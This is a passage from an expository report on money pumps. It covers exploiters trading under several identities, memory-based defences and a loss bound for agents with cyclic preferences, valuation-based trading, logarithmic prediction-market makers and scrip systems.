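If Smith, Jones and Brown all belong to one exploiter, their trades now go into a single account, and under the net-account rule the agent refuses the third leg. The exploiter has made $2 and can't make more by using his other names.

He could still recruit two accomplices, each with a genuine credential. The credentials would correctly show that the three are different people, but not that they are working together. The accomplices would presumably want a share of the takings, which would add to his costs just as a higher price for names would.

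### Guessing from the pattern of offers

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends using identities' behaviour to detect groups that are connected. For example, an agent could check whether strangers keep offering the good that comes next in its cycle.

Suppose either one exploiter is behind all the strangers and always offers the next leg, or the strangers are honest and unconnected and each offers it half the time. The agent begins by giving the exploiter a probability of 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. Each offer of the next leg is twice as likely if there is an exploiter, so it doubles the odds. After *n* such offers in a row, the probability is

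2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 99)

The probability is about 7% after three offers and 39% after six. It first exceeds 50% at the seventh offer, when it reaches 56%. By then, an agent that accepted the first six offers has completed two laps and lost $6.

The inference is slower if honest traders know the agent's tastes, because anyone who sees that it owns a B and likes Cs has a good reason to offer it a C. If honest strangers offer the next leg nine times in ten, the probability doesn't pass one half until the forty-fourth offer, but an agent that started with $10 runs out of money after the tenth leg. The inference is quick only when honest strangers would rarely make a suitable offer. If just one in twenty would, the second such offer brings the probability to 80%.

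An exploiter who knows that the agent is watching can copy the honest strangers. If he offers the next leg half the time and something irrelevant otherwise, as they do, the agent learns nothing from his offers and the probability stays at 1%. He then needs twice as many offers on average to complete the pump.

### Three honest dealers

Suppose that identity checks work perfectly. Three dealers approach the agent, and it knows that they are different people who have never met. Each offers one good for $1.

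| Trader | Comes with | Leaves with |
|---|---|---|
| First dealer | B | A and $1 |
| Second dealer | C | B and $1 |
| Third dealer | A | C and $1 |
| Agent | A and $10 | A and $7 |

The agent still loses $3, though none of the dealers set out to exploit it and none gained more than the price of one sale. The earlier proof about per-partner policies therefore applies to real people as well as invented names. An agent that accepts every leg from a new partner can lose all its money to enough honest partners. Better identity checks could even do harm if the agent became less careful after learning that the dealers were unconnected.

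Dougherty makes a related point about intentions in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014). His trader, Mr Whippee, takes a customer called Jones round a cycle of three ice-cream flavours and charges her only for the first exchange. He lets her choose the fee, however small, and insists on it only as a token. She still ends up with her original flavour and less money. Dougherty says the exploitation shouldn't distract us, since Mr Whippee might be a kindly old man who wants people to have the ice cream they prefer. Jones could at least keep a record of Mr Whippee, because he makes every offer. The three dealers are as innocent as he is, but a customer trading with them would have no such record to keep.

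### What one exploiter can do that three dealers can't

An exploiter who controls all the trading identities is still more dangerous than three dealers who happen to arrive in the right order, partly because he can persist. Dougherty describes Rabinowicz's version of the pump, in which the trader makes exactly three offers, each based on what the agent owns at the time. If the agent refuses, it gets the same offer again. With the usual goods and a $1 fee, an agent that reasons backwards from the end will accept all three.

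At the last offer, the agent will swap whatever it has for the good it prefers. Suppose it accepted the first offer and now has B and $9. If it accepts the second, it ends with A and $7. If it refuses, it gets the same offer again and ends with C and $8. It prefers A and $7, so it accepts. If it instead refused the first offer, it still has A and $10. Accepting the second offer then leads to C and $8, and refusing leads to B and $9, so it also accepts in this case. At the first offer, then, accepting leads to A and $7 and refusing leads to C and $8. The agent accepts and goes through the whole cycle, even though it foresaw every offer. Unconnected dealers could produce the same result only if the agent could count on the dealer with the right offer being there each time.

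The exploiter also controls the timing. Suppose the agent meets one stranger a day. If half of all honest strangers offer the next leg, a lap takes six days on average, and if only one in twenty does, it takes sixty. An exploiter who sends every stranger completes a lap in three days. The agent pays $3 a lap in each case, but with honest dealers there is more time for it to notice what is happening or for its tastes to change.

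An exploiter can also look for agents with cyclic preferences and charge each as much as it would pay, whereas a dealer with an ordinary shop charges everyone about the same. The exploiter can take $6 a lap from an agent willing to pay $2 for every swap, while the three dealers take $3. A perfect identity check could save this agent from the exploiter's prices, but the agent would still lose $3 a lap to the dealers.

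## What the agent must record about its own holdings

The agent lost $3 to the three honest dealers, so it needs a defence that works whoever is selling. Adding up its accounts shows the difference between what it owns now and what it owned at the start, but an exploiter can still get past an agent that makes only that comparison.

### Present holdings only

Suppose the agent remembers nothing and looks only at what it owns now. Its policy then has the form

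reply = *g*(offer, present holding)

After one lap, the agent owns A and $7. An agent that began the day with A and $7 and has never traded is in the same state, so the policy gives both the same reply to the next offer. That state does not record the first agent's $3 loss. If the first agent still values a B at a dollar more than an A, it starts a second lap.

An agent needs no memory to avoid a money pump if its strict preferences over holdings contain no cycle and it makes a swap only when it strictly prefers the result. If such an agent started with A and $10 and ended with A and $7, it would have preferred each new holding to the one before. But it also prefers A and $10 to A and $7, so its preferences would form a cycle, contradicting the assumption.

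This also covers an agent that cannot rank some of its options. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither, and still prefers neither when a dollar is added to the egg. The post calls this a preferential gap. If she accepts any swap she has no preference against, she might trade the egg for the album and then trade the album and a dollar to get the egg back.

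Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that agents who regard some options as incommensurate in value can reasonably use the heuristic of keeping the status quo. If the owner keeps the egg until someone offers her something she strictly prefers, she never makes the first swap and doesn't need to remember anything. The heuristic doesn't help an agent whose strict preferences run in a circle, because every swap gives it something it strictly prefers.

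### The starting holding

Suppose the agent writes down what it began with, A and $10, and refuses any swap that would leave it with A and less than $10. In the usual cycle, this works as well as adding up the accounts did, and the agent stops at C and $8.

The exploiter can avoid this rule by never bringing the agent back to A. If there is a fourth good, D, and the agent prefers B to A, C to B, D to C, and B to D, the exploiter can sell it a B and then trade it from B to C, C to D, and D back to B.

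| Swap | The agent gets | What it then owns |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A and $10 |
| 1 | B | B and $9 |
| 2 | C | C and $8 |
| 3 | D | D and $7 |
| 4 | B | B and $6 |
| 5 | C | C and $5 |
| 6 | D | D and $4 |
| 7 | B | B and $3 |

The agent has had a B three times, each time with $3 less than before. It has never been offered an A, so it has had no reason to refuse. After the tenth swap it has a B and no money.

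The sum of its accounts doesn't reveal the problem either. After the fourth swap, the total shows one A given up, one B gained and $4 paid, just as it would after a single expensive purchase. An agent that thinks a B is worth $4 more than an A would see nothing wrong, although it could have stopped after the first swap with a B and $9.

The agent could use its starting holding in a stricter test. *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) studies a standard of rational choice that requires only that the chosen option be at least as good as a reference option, such as the status quo. If the reference is whatever the agent owns at the moment, every trade in the pump meets the standard. If the reference stays fixed at A and $10, the agent refuses C and $8 in the original cycle, because it prefers A to C and would also have less money.

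With four goods, the less the agent values A, the good it started with, the more the exploiter can take before the agent refuses to trade. Suppose the agent would pay up to $6 to have any of the other three goods instead. It then considers B, C or D with at least $4 to be at least as good as A and $10, so it accepts the pump's trades until it has D and $4, and then refuses.

### Every past holding

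The agent can close this gap by remembering everything it has held and refusing any trade that would leave it with the same goods as an earlier holding and less money. With four goods, it buys B, C and D as before. When someone offers it another B for $1, it refuses and keeps D and $7, because the swap would leave it with a B and $6, and it once had a B and $9.

It doesn't have to store its whole history to do this. For each good, it needs only the largest amount of money it has ever had together with that good:

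| Good | Most money held with it |
|---|---|
| A | $10 |
| B | $9 |
| C | $8 |
| D | $7 |

Before accepting an offer, the agent looks up the good it would get and compares the amount in the table with what it would have left. The table doesn't need dates or names. An exploiter who repeats a refused offer, as Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter does, gets the same answer each time because the table hasn't changed.

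An agent that plans ahead can also benefit from remembering what it has given up. Gustafsson considers an agent that surveys every outcome it can still reach, plans for an acceptable one, and repeats this at each step. Such an agent may prefer some other outcome to whichever one it picks, as Mr. S. did with jobs, so Gustafsson tries a weaker test. The test rules out outcome A only if the agent prefers some other available outcome, B, both to A and to every outcome it likes less than A.

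At the start of the three-good cycle, this test lets the agent plan to get C and $8, but not A and $7. It rules out A and $7 because that holding beats only C and $8, and the agent prefers A and $10 to both. After two swaps, A and $10 is no longer available, so the agent compares only C and $8 with A and $7, and the test allows A and $7. Gustafsson concludes that planning this way doesn't protect the agent from the money pump. If the agent had kept A and $10 in the comparison, it would have rejected A and $7 at the last step for the same reason as at the first.

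### The most it can lose

An agent that never accepts a dominated holding can lose only a limited amount, however many traders it meets. The bound and its proof are original to this report. Suppose there are *N* possible goods, the agent always holds exactly one of them, and only swaps change what it owns. If it never pays more than *f* for a swap, then

total loss ≤ (*N* − 1)*f*

where the loss is the money it began with minus the money it has now.

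The proof is short if every swap costs something. The agent then has less money after each swap, so it can never take back a good it has already held. Each swap must therefore bring it a good it has never held. It began with one of the *N* goods, so it can make at most *N* − 1 swaps, each costing at most *f*.

Some swaps might be free, or a trader might even pay the agent to make one. The agent can then return to an earlier good, provided it has at least as much money as it had when it held that good before. To cover this case, we find the last time the agent held its starting good. It had at least as much money then as at the start, so we can cut all the swaps before that point without removing any net loss.

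The agent's next swap gives it a second good and costs at most *f*. When the agent last held that good, it again had at least as much money as just after this swap, so we can cut out the loop in between. We repeat this until we reach the agent's present holding. The remaining path contains no good twice, so it has at most *N* − 1 swaps. Together these cost at most (*N* − 1)*f*, and the loops we cut out could only have added money.

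The proof doesn't refer to the identities of the agent's trading partners, so the bound is the same whether the agent trades with one exploiter, one exploiter under fifty names, or fifty honest dealers. It doesn't refer to the agent's preferences either, so the bound also protects the owner of the egg, who would refuse to take it back if that left them a dollar poorer.

With three goods and a $1 fee, the agent can lose at most $2, and it loses that much when it stops with C and $8. With four goods it can lose at most $3, as it does when it stops with D and $7. The agent loses the maximum in both examples, so no smaller bound would hold in every case. Mr. S. has three jobs to choose from and pays $25 for each exchange, so he could lose at most $50.

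In Rabinowicz's cycle of a hundred alternatives, an agent paying a dollar a swap can lose at most $99, however many names the exploiter uses. An agent with only $10 could still lose all of it.

The bound grows much faster if the agent can own several goods at once. Ten goods form 1,024 possible collections, counting the empty one, so an agent that can own any of these collections could lose up to $1,023. An exploiter can also raise *N* by offering near-copies of the same good.

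### Wages, dinners and cups of coffee

Money that the agent earns or spends outside its trades can mislead it. Suppose it starts a lap with A and $10, earns $3 in wages, and loses $3 through its trades. It ends the lap with A and $10 again, so it doesn't notice a dominated holding. The exploiter can take the agent's whole wage this way on every lap.

Spending causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent has C and $8 and spends $4 on dinner. Someone then offers it A and $3 for its C. Accepting would leave it with A and $7, and it refuses because it once had A and $10. But its trades would have left it a dollar ahead, since it paid $2 to get from A to C and would have received $3 to go back.

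The agent can avoid both mistakes by recording a trading balance instead of the cash it holds. The balance starts at zero and changes only when the agent pays or receives money in a swap. In the three-good cycle, the agent starts with A and a balance of zero, then has B at −$1 and C at −$2. Taking A back for another dollar would bring the balance to −$3, whatever the agent has earned or eaten in the meantime. The bound then applies to what the agent loses by trading.

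Goods the agent uses up need separate treatment. A customer who buys a coffee every morning has the same good as yesterday and a lower trading balance, so the rule would stop her after the first cup. But she has also drunk yesterday's coffee, which she wanted. To apply the rule to her, we would have to count the coffees she has drunk as part of what her money has bought.

### A running total of fees

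A simpler record is one number, the total the agent has paid in fees. The agent sets a cap, say $3, and refuses any swap that would take the total above it. In the three-good cycle, the agent accepts three swaps, ends with A and $7, and refuses the next swap, so the cap allows one complete lap but prevents a second.

A cap of $2 would have stopped the agent when it held C and $8, but the agent would need to know the length of the cycle to choose that figure. A cap does keep the loss from growing with the number of goods. In the cycle of a hundred alternatives, an agent with a $3 cap loses $3 instead of up to $99.

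But the cap blocks good purchases as well as bad ones. Suppose an honest dealer offers the agent ten goods in turn for $1 each, and the agent prefers each good, even after the fee, to everything it had before. An agent that remembers its past holdings buys all ten, but one with a $3 cap stops after the third, even though the trades never return it to an earlier holding.

Resetting the total each month would let the agent trade again, but would also let the exploiter collect $3 a month indefinitely. The agent could instead keep no record and refuse to let its money fall below $7. This has the same effect as a $3 cap while the agent has no other income, but a wage would raise its money above $7 and the pump could start again.

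A cap on total fees is more useful as a backup to refusing dominated holdings. An agent that does both can't lose more than the smaller of the cap and (*N* − 1)*f*. It can set the cap high enough to leave room for ordinary trading, and rely on it only when there are so many goods that (*N* − 1)*f* gives little protection.

### Stopping one trade earlier

The agent that remembers every past holding stops at C and $8. It has avoided paying to get back to A, but it still prefers the A and $10 it started with and gave up voluntarily.

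Whether the exploiter has pumped this agent depends on the definition of a money pump. According to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), the victim of a money pump pays a fee and ends up back in an earlier position. The agent with C and $8 has not done that. But the paper also treats immunity to money pumps as a less demanding goal than choosing an undominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would do at least as well whatever happens and better in at least one case.

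Elga and Gustafsson (2026) describe agents subject to money pumps as giving up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free. Their paper is about people who dislike bets with unknown odds, but we can ask whether the description also fits the agent here. It gave up A and $10, which it could have kept for free, and received C, so it is worse off by its own comparison of the two holdings. But the coffee drinker who ends up with one lump of sugar instead of three has at least gained something she cares about, which is having less sugar.

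A stricter rule avoids this result. Under this rule, the agent refuses any holding it likes less than one it has had before. It accepts B and $9, because it prefers that to A and $10. It then refuses C and $8, because it prefers A and $10 to that. It ends with B and $9, having paid $1 for something it wanted, and has held nothing it likes better.

*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a similar policy for agents with preferential gaps. An agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything to which it strictly prefers that option. After trading the egg for the album, the owner will not take back the egg with a dollar less. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg with a dollar less to the album.

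The post argues that the policy never requires such an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the end. Suppose the agent strictly preferred X to Y and Y to Z, but the policy forced it to take Z over Y because it had earlier turned down X. Because its strict preferences are transitive, it would also prefer X to Z. Both remaining options would then be worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this would have kept X.

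That argument fails for an agent with cyclic preferences. Let X be A and $10, Y be C and $8, and Z be B and $9. The agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. It therefore had a good reason to trade X for Z, but the policy then makes it refuse Y, which it prefers to Z. The stricter rule protects this agent by sometimes overriding its preferences.

An agent with cyclic preferences also has to be careful about what it counts as turned down. The policy in the post covers offers the agent refused as well as goods it gave up. Suppose the agent has B and $9, refuses C and $8, and then gets the same offer again. The policy now forbids both choices. The agent can't accept, because it earlier turned down A and $10, which it prefers to C and $8. It can't keep B and $9 either, because it has turned down C and $8, which it prefers to B and $9. The post doesn't recommend the policy for agents like this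 one, and the stricter rule avoids the problem because it applies only to past holdings.

### Trades the agent gives up

The rules differ in how much they let an exploiter take and how often they interfere with honest trade. The table assumes that the agent starts with $10, pays $1 per swap and, in the four-good case, prefers B, C and D to A by a wide margin. The last column shows the honest dealer's series of ten improvements.

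| What the agent refuses | Where it stops with A, B and C | Where it stops with A, then B, C and D | Improvements it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as it sees only its present holding | B and $0 | B and $0 | 10 |
| The starting good with less money | C and $8 | B and $0 | 10 |
| Any past good with less money | C and $8 | D and $7 | 10 |
| Any swap that takes total fees above $3 | A and $7 | D and $7 | 3 |
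| Anything it likes less than a past holding | B and $9 | C and $8 | 10 |

Both rules that use every past holding let the agent buy all ten improvements, because it never returns to an earlier good or to anything it likes less. They block trades it wants only when its preferences form a cycle or change.

Under the stricter rule, an agent with B and $9 refuses to trade for C and $8, although it would prefer to have them. It refuses even if the seller is honest and nobody will ever offer it an A again. The item it ends up with also depends on the one it started with. An agent that starts with A buys B and stops, one that starts with B buys C and stops, and one that starts with C buys A and stops. All three have the same preferences, but each refuses a swap that one of the others accepts.

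Refusing only dominated holdings allows more trades, but it can still produce an odd refusal. Suppose the agent has C and $8, and a friend offers to swap an A for the C for free. The agent would rather have A and $8. But it once had A and $10, so it refuses, and would agree only if the friend added at least $2.

The agent could instead refuse to pay for any good it has held before, but accept such a good for free. The exploiter would still collect no more than (*N* − 1)*f* in fees, because each paid swap would have to give the agent a good it had never held. But the agent could then finish with A and $8, having paid $2 for nothing. It would also miss some profitable trades. If it had traded its A for a B and $5, it could not pay $1 to get the A back, although doing so would leave it $4 richer than when it started.

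A record of past holdings also does not show changes of taste. Someone might pay to exchange a flat in the city for one by the sea, live there happily for ten years, and then want to pay to move back. If she gave up the city flat only because she liked the sea better at the time, her preferences are not cyclic. But her record looks like that of an agent in a money pump, and either rule would stop her from moving back.

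### Safe without being consistent

An agent can avoid money pumps by never trading, so it matters how many trades a safe agent can still make. If it aims only to avoid dominated holdings, it can't do better than to refuse exactly the swaps that would produce them, because accepting any of those swaps would immediately leave it with the same goods as before and less money.

In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden work with an agent's behaviour and ask whether the threat of a money pump is enough to justify the standard assumptions about consistency. They formally define invulnerability to money pumps and add a requirement they call maximal opportunism. As the name suggests, a maximally opportunist agent does not stay safe by passing up gains it could have taken. This requirement excludes an agent that stays safe by refusing to trade.

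They show that inconsistent behaviour can be both maximally opportunist and invulnerable. The agent with a table of past holdings is a simple example of invulnerability. Its preferences still form a cycle, and it acts on each of them when its record allows, but nobody can take more than $2 from it. Showing that this agent is also maximally opportunist in their formal sense would take a further argument.

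Cubitt and Sugden add two conditions to maximal opportunism to recover the standard picture of a consistent agent. Together these imply that the agent's choices fit a single ordering of its options and satisfy the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two gambles should not depend on outcomes the gambles share. The need for these conditions weakens the claim that an agent must have consistent preferences to keep its money. An agent could still rank all its holdings by one number, and it would then need no record of the past to avoid the pump.

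## Trading by one valuation of all holdings

Suppose an agent gives every possible holding a number that depends only on the goods and money in it, and makes a swap only if the number goes up. Suppose also that more money with the same goods always means a higher number. The agent's preferences then contain no cycle, so it can avoid a money pump without remembering its partners or its past holdings.

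For example, let the agent count an A as worth $5, a B as $7 and a C as $9, and add its cash.

| Holding | Valuation |
|---|---|
| A and $10 | $15 |
| B and $9 | $16 |
| C and $8 | $17 |
| A and $7 | $12 |

The agent buys the B and then the C, because each purchase raises the number by $1. It refuses to pay for the A, which would lower the number by $5. A trader would have to pay the agent more than $4 to get it to swap its C for an A.

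### Gains around a closed path

Write V for the valuation and *h*₀, *h*₁, ..., *h*ₙ for the agent's successive holdings. The gains from its trades add up to

[V(*h*₁) − V(*h*₀)] + [V(*h*₂) − V(*h*₁)] + ... + [V(*h*ₙ) − V(*h*ₙ₋₁)] = V(*h*ₙ) − V(*h*₀)

because every holding in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the agent ends with exactly what it began with, the gains sum to zero. If it ends with the same goods and less money, they sum to less than zero, so at least one trade must have lowered the valuation. The agent refuses that trade. In the example, the three gains are $1, $1 and −$5, and their sum of −$3 equals the fees for the lap.

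This sum doesn't depend on who the seller is, so an exploiter gains nothing by using several identities, provided the agent applies the same valuation to everyone. Suppose instead that the agent counts a B as worth $2 more than an A when it deals with Smith, but only $1 more when it deals with Jones. Smith sells it a B for an A and $1.80. Jones then gives it an A and $1.20 for the B. The agent gains 20 cents on each trade by the valuation it uses for that partner, but it ends up with an A again and 60 cents less. A trader can also exploit a valuation that changes over time, by selling the agent a good when the agent values it highly and buying it back later for less.

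### Constructing a valuation

Conversely, if no closed series of swaps can cost an agent money, we can construct a valuation that its trades never lower, even if the agent has never thought of one.

Suppose there are finitely many goods, and let *w*(X, Y) be the most the agent would pay to swap an X for a Y, whatever its wealth. The amount is negative if someone would have to pay the agent. Nobody can pump this agent if these amounts add up to zero or less around every closed path. Choose one good, A, as the starting point, set V(A) = 0, and for every other good let

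V(Y) = the largest total of these amounts along any path from A to Y

A largest total exists because going around a loop never adds to the total. Any path to X can continue with a swap to Y, so V(Y) is at least V(X) + *w*(X, Y). The agent therefore never pays more for a swap than the rise in V, so V plus the agent's cash never falls.

Suppose these are the most the agent would pay:

| It gives up | For an A | For a B | For a C |
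|---|---|---|---|
| A | | $2 | $2 |
| B | −$3 | | $1 |
| C | −$4 | −$2 | |

The best path to B is the direct one, so V(B) is $2. The best path to C goes through B, so V(C) is $3. This agent pays at most $2 to swap an A for a B but wants at least $3 to swap back. It turns down some trades that the valuation would allow, such as giving an A and $2.50 for a C, but this doesn't make it exploitable.

The same construction fails for the agent with the preference cycle. That agent pays $1 on each leg, so the direct path from A to B totals $1. A path that goes once around the cycle first totals $4, and one that goes around twice totals $7. Each extra trip around the cycle raises the total, so there is no largest total and therefore no valuation.

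### A market maker for bets

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if a particular event happens. Some of these markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices set by a formula. It may trade with any number of strangers, so it needs a rule that works without information about their identities.

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed such a market maker and examined its logarithmic version, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, analysed further. The rule is usually written as a cost function:

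C(*q*) = *b* ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*))

Here *q*ᵢ is the number of shares in outcome *i* that traders currently hold, and *q* is the list of these numbers for all outcomes. The sum Σ runs over the outcomes, exp is the exponential function and ln is the natural logarithm. The designer chooses *b*, a positive number that controls how slowly prices move. A trader who wants a bundle of shares *r* pays

C(*q* + *r*) − C(*q*)

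and a negative number in *r* means a sale. The price of a very small purchase of outcome *i* is exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to $1.

The market maker values its position at its cash minus C(*q*). Each trade changes the cash and C(*q*) by the same amount, so the valuation does not change.

Let *b* be 100, and suppose the outcomes are Yes and No and nobody has bought anything yet. Ten Yes shares then cost

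100 ln(exp(0.1) + 1) − 100 ln 2 ≈ $5.12

An exploiter could instead buy five shares as Smith and five as Jones, and then sell all ten as Brown.

| Trade | Yes shares held afterwards | Yes price afterwards | Market maker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith buys 5 | 5 | $0.512 | $2.53 |
| Jones buys 5 | 10 | $0.525 | $2.59 |
| Brown sells 10 | 0 | $0.500 | −$5.12 |

Smith and Jones together pay the same $5.12 as a single buyer would. Jones pays more than Smith because Smith's purchase raised the price, but Smith would have faced the same increase if he had made the second purchase too. When Brown sells, completing the closed path, the market maker returns exactly what it collected, so the exploiter trading under all three names makes nothing.

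### Path independence

Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, call this property path independence. Their condition is that a bundle must cost the same however a trader splits the purchase. If *r* consists of *r*′ and *r*″, then after any history of trades,

cost of *r* = cost of *r*′ + cost of *r*″ once someone has bought *r*′

They prove that path independence alone forces the market maker to charge by a cost function. Let C(*q*) be the price of buying the whole bundle *q* from a market that has made no sales. Buying *q* and then *r* must cost as much as buying *q* + *r* at once, so the second purchase must cost C(*q* + *r*) − C(*q*), whatever order the earlier sales came in. The market maker therefore needs to remember only the totals in *q*, not the individual trades.

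A path-independent market maker can still accept trades that are guaranteed to lose it money. Cotton (2026), in *Non-Convex Market Makers*, points out that the charges on a round trip cancel under any cost function, and treats freedom from guaranteed losses as a separate condition. In one of his examples, the cost function is C(*q*) = 100*q* for a share that can never pay more than $1. The market maker charges $100 for a share and refunds $100 when it is returned, so nobody gains from a round trip. But anyone can sell it a share for $100 and owe at most $1 later.

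To rule this out, the average price per share in every possible trade must lie within the range of the share's possible payouts. The logarithmic rule meets this condition. An agent that trades by a valuation also needs that valuation to be sensible. If it values a pencil at $1,000, it will pay $999 for one, even if it never trades in a cycle.

### What informed traders can win

The logarithmic market maker can still lose money to better-informed traders. If someone knows that the answer is Yes and buys 200 Yes shares at the start, she pays $143.38 and later collects $200. Her profit of $56.62 is the market maker's loss. This isn't a money pump, because she would have lost $143.38 if the answer had been No.

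Hanson's original description of the rule explains why such losses have a limit. Each trader replaces the current probabilities with new ones. He receives a reward that depends on how much probability he gave to what actually happened, and he pays the previous trader's reward. All the payments in the middle cancel, so what the traders win as a group depends only on the first and last probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, the market maker's loss is

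*b* ln(last price of the winning outcome / its first price)

The first price in the example is $0.50 and the last can't exceed $1, so the loss can't exceed 100 ln 2, or about $69.31. This limit doesn't depend on how many traders there are or how many identities each one uses.

A patron has to cover this loss, and may be willing to because they can learn what the traders know from the prices. With a *b* of 1,000, ten shares would cost $5.01, so small bets would barely move the price, but the patron's maximum loss would rise to $693.15. Abernethy and colleagues prove that a similar trade-off holds for a much wider class of market makers.

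A patron who starts the price away from 50 cents takes a different risk. If she thinks Yes has a 90% chance and starts the price at 90 cents, she will lose at most $32.51 on average to traders who learn the answer, but she could lose up to $230.26 if the answer is No.

Because round trips are free, the market maker earns nothing from uninformed traders who buy and later sell, so it can't use their business to cover its losses to informed traders. Cotton describes the usual fix, a fee on every share traded. At one cent a share, the round trip made by Smith, Jones and Brown would earn the market maker 20 cents. Splitting the trades wouldn't reduce the fee, since the fee on ten shares is ten cents whether they are bought in one purchase or two.

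### When false names still help

Hanson warns of two ways the patron could still become a money pump. One arises when a market covers too many events for anyone to compute the prices exactly. Thirty yes-or-no questions already have more than a billion possible combinations of answers. If the market maker approximates some probabilities, a trader who finds a pattern in the errors can bet one way at the approximate price and the other way through bets that the market maker prices exactly. The market maker has in effect given one holding two values, as the agent did when it used one valuation for Smith and another for Jones.

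The other danger is a trader who collects when he wins and can't pay when he loses, and false names help him here too. Suppose the market maker lets Smith sell ten Yes shares that he doesn't own. Smith receives $4.88 and owes $10 if the answer is Yes. Jones then buys ten Yes shares for $4.88. If Smith and Jones are the same person, he has spent nothing overall. Nobody owes anything if the answer is No, but if it is Yes, he collects $10 as Jones and disappears without paying the $10 he owes as Smith.

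Hanson would fix the problem by making each trader show, before he bets, that he can cover his worst outcome. Smith could set aside the $4.88 he received and deposit another $5.12. The market maker still doesn't need to know who Smith is, since this money covers the debt whether or not he comes back.

### Earning money under several names

The most that several trading identities can win also depends on where their money comes from. Some online communities use scrip, an artificial currency that members earn by doing jobs for each other and spend to have jobs done. Friedman, Halpern and Kash (2006), in *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks*, studied a system in which every job costs one dollar of scrip and one randomly chosen volunteer does it.

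If every new member received $5, someone could register ten names and collect $50 without working. Friedman and colleagues therefore start newcomers with no money. A person with many names must then do *d* jobs in total to earn *d* dollars, and moving money between names doesn't create any.

This rule doesn't protect a member with circular preferences. If she pays a dollar of scrip for each swap, the exploiter earns every dollar by giving her a good she asked for.

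Friedman and colleagues also concede that false names can help their owner indirectly. In their model, someone with more names gets more chances to request a job, but they regard this as an artefact, since extra names don't make anyone need more done. He can also influence the price of a job by adding or withdrawing names, because the system adjusts the price to the number of members, though in a large network this would take a great many names. They take more seriously his greater chance of being chosen when he volunteers, which makes money easier to earn and lets him keep less in reserve.

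In *Manipulating Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009) work out how much this last advantage is worth. Let *r* be a member's chance of earning a dollar in a given round, if he volunteers, divided by his chance of needing to spend one. Suppose he volunteers whenever he has less than *k* dollars. In the long run, the share of his requests that he can pay for is

(*r* − *r*ᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − *r*ᵏ⁺¹)

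or *k*/(*k* + 1) if *r* is exactly 1. Take a member with a *k* of 5 who is half as likely to earn a dollar as to need one, and suppose that each extra name adds as much to his chance of earning as the first.

| Names | *r* | Requests he can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 49% |
| 2 | 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 98% |

A second identity is worth a great deal to him but a fourth is worth very little, so even a modest charge for each identity would limit how many he adds. But as more people add identities, members with only one find it harder to get work, which gives them a reason to add identities too. Kash and colleagues therefore advise designers to discourage extra identities early.

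False names can sometimes help everyone, because a few members with many names can nearly always afford to request a job, which gives other people more chances to earn. But *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) warns that the same process can make the system collapse, because people who feel rich enough stop working. Its example is a babysitting cooperative in Washington that issued so many coupons that couples who wanted an evening out could no longer find a sitter.

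### What the agent gives up

An agent whose preferences form a cycle can't keep all those preferences if it adopts a valuation, because no set of numbers can put B above A, C above B and A above C. It has to drop at least one preference, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which.

| Preference it drops | Its new ranking, best first | Where it stops if it starts with A and $10 |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | C, B, A | C and $8 |
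| C over B | B, A, C | B and $9 |
| B over A | A, C, B | A and $10 |

The last column assumes that the agent will still pay $1 for any swap to an option higher in its new ranking. Each choice keeps the agent safe from the pump, but the agent may care about what it loses. If the coffee drinker ranks the cup with one lump of sugar first, she has to stop minding that it tastes less sweet than the cup with three. Mr. S. would have to stop caring about either the higher rank or the higher salary in at least one of his comparisons.

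An agent that keeps its cyclic preferences and refuses dominated holdings also limits its loss and can stop at C and $8, but it must refuse even a free swap back to A, which it prefers to C. The agent that ranks C first refuses the same swap because it no longer wants A. The valuation has therefore replaced this agent's original preferences instead of protecting them. Whether the agent concedes that the cycle was irrational by adopting the valuation is a separate question.

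## When two holdings count as the same

An agent that keeps its cyclic preferences can protect its money by refusing to take back a good it has already held if it would have less money than it had the last time. But this works only if the agent recognises the good. So far, this report has assumed that all units of A are identical, which is rarely true of real goods.

### Near-copies

Suppose the agent has reached C and $8. The exploiter takes the A he received in the first swap, paints a small dot on it and offers it as a new good, A₂. The agent keeps a table of the most money it has held with each good. The table has no row for A₂, so the agent pays a dollar to trade C for A₂ and now has $7. The exploiter can then sell it a dotted B, a dotted C and an A with two dots.

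Each swap must now bring the agent something it has never held, so *m* laps take 3*m* different goods, just as they took 3*m* names against an agent that dealt only once with each partner. Making a good count as different with a dot of paint probably costs less than creating a new identity. The agent still can't lose more than (*N* − 1)*f*, but the exploiter now decides how large *N* is.

People may do something similar to themselves. The opening post of the forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests that money pumps might be common but hard to notice because we persuade ourselves that equivalent goods are different.

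If A₂ is a different good from A, the agent's preferences don't form a cycle. The agent prefers B to A, C to B and A₂ to C, which is an ordinary ranking with A₂ at the top. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, warns that if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can remove any cycle this way, so a rule against cycles rules out nothing. He discusses a remedy by the philosopher John Broome, who would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Filipović objects that this is hard to apply, because to know whether a difference changes an outcome's value, we may first need to know whether the agent can rationally care about it, which is what we were trying to find out.

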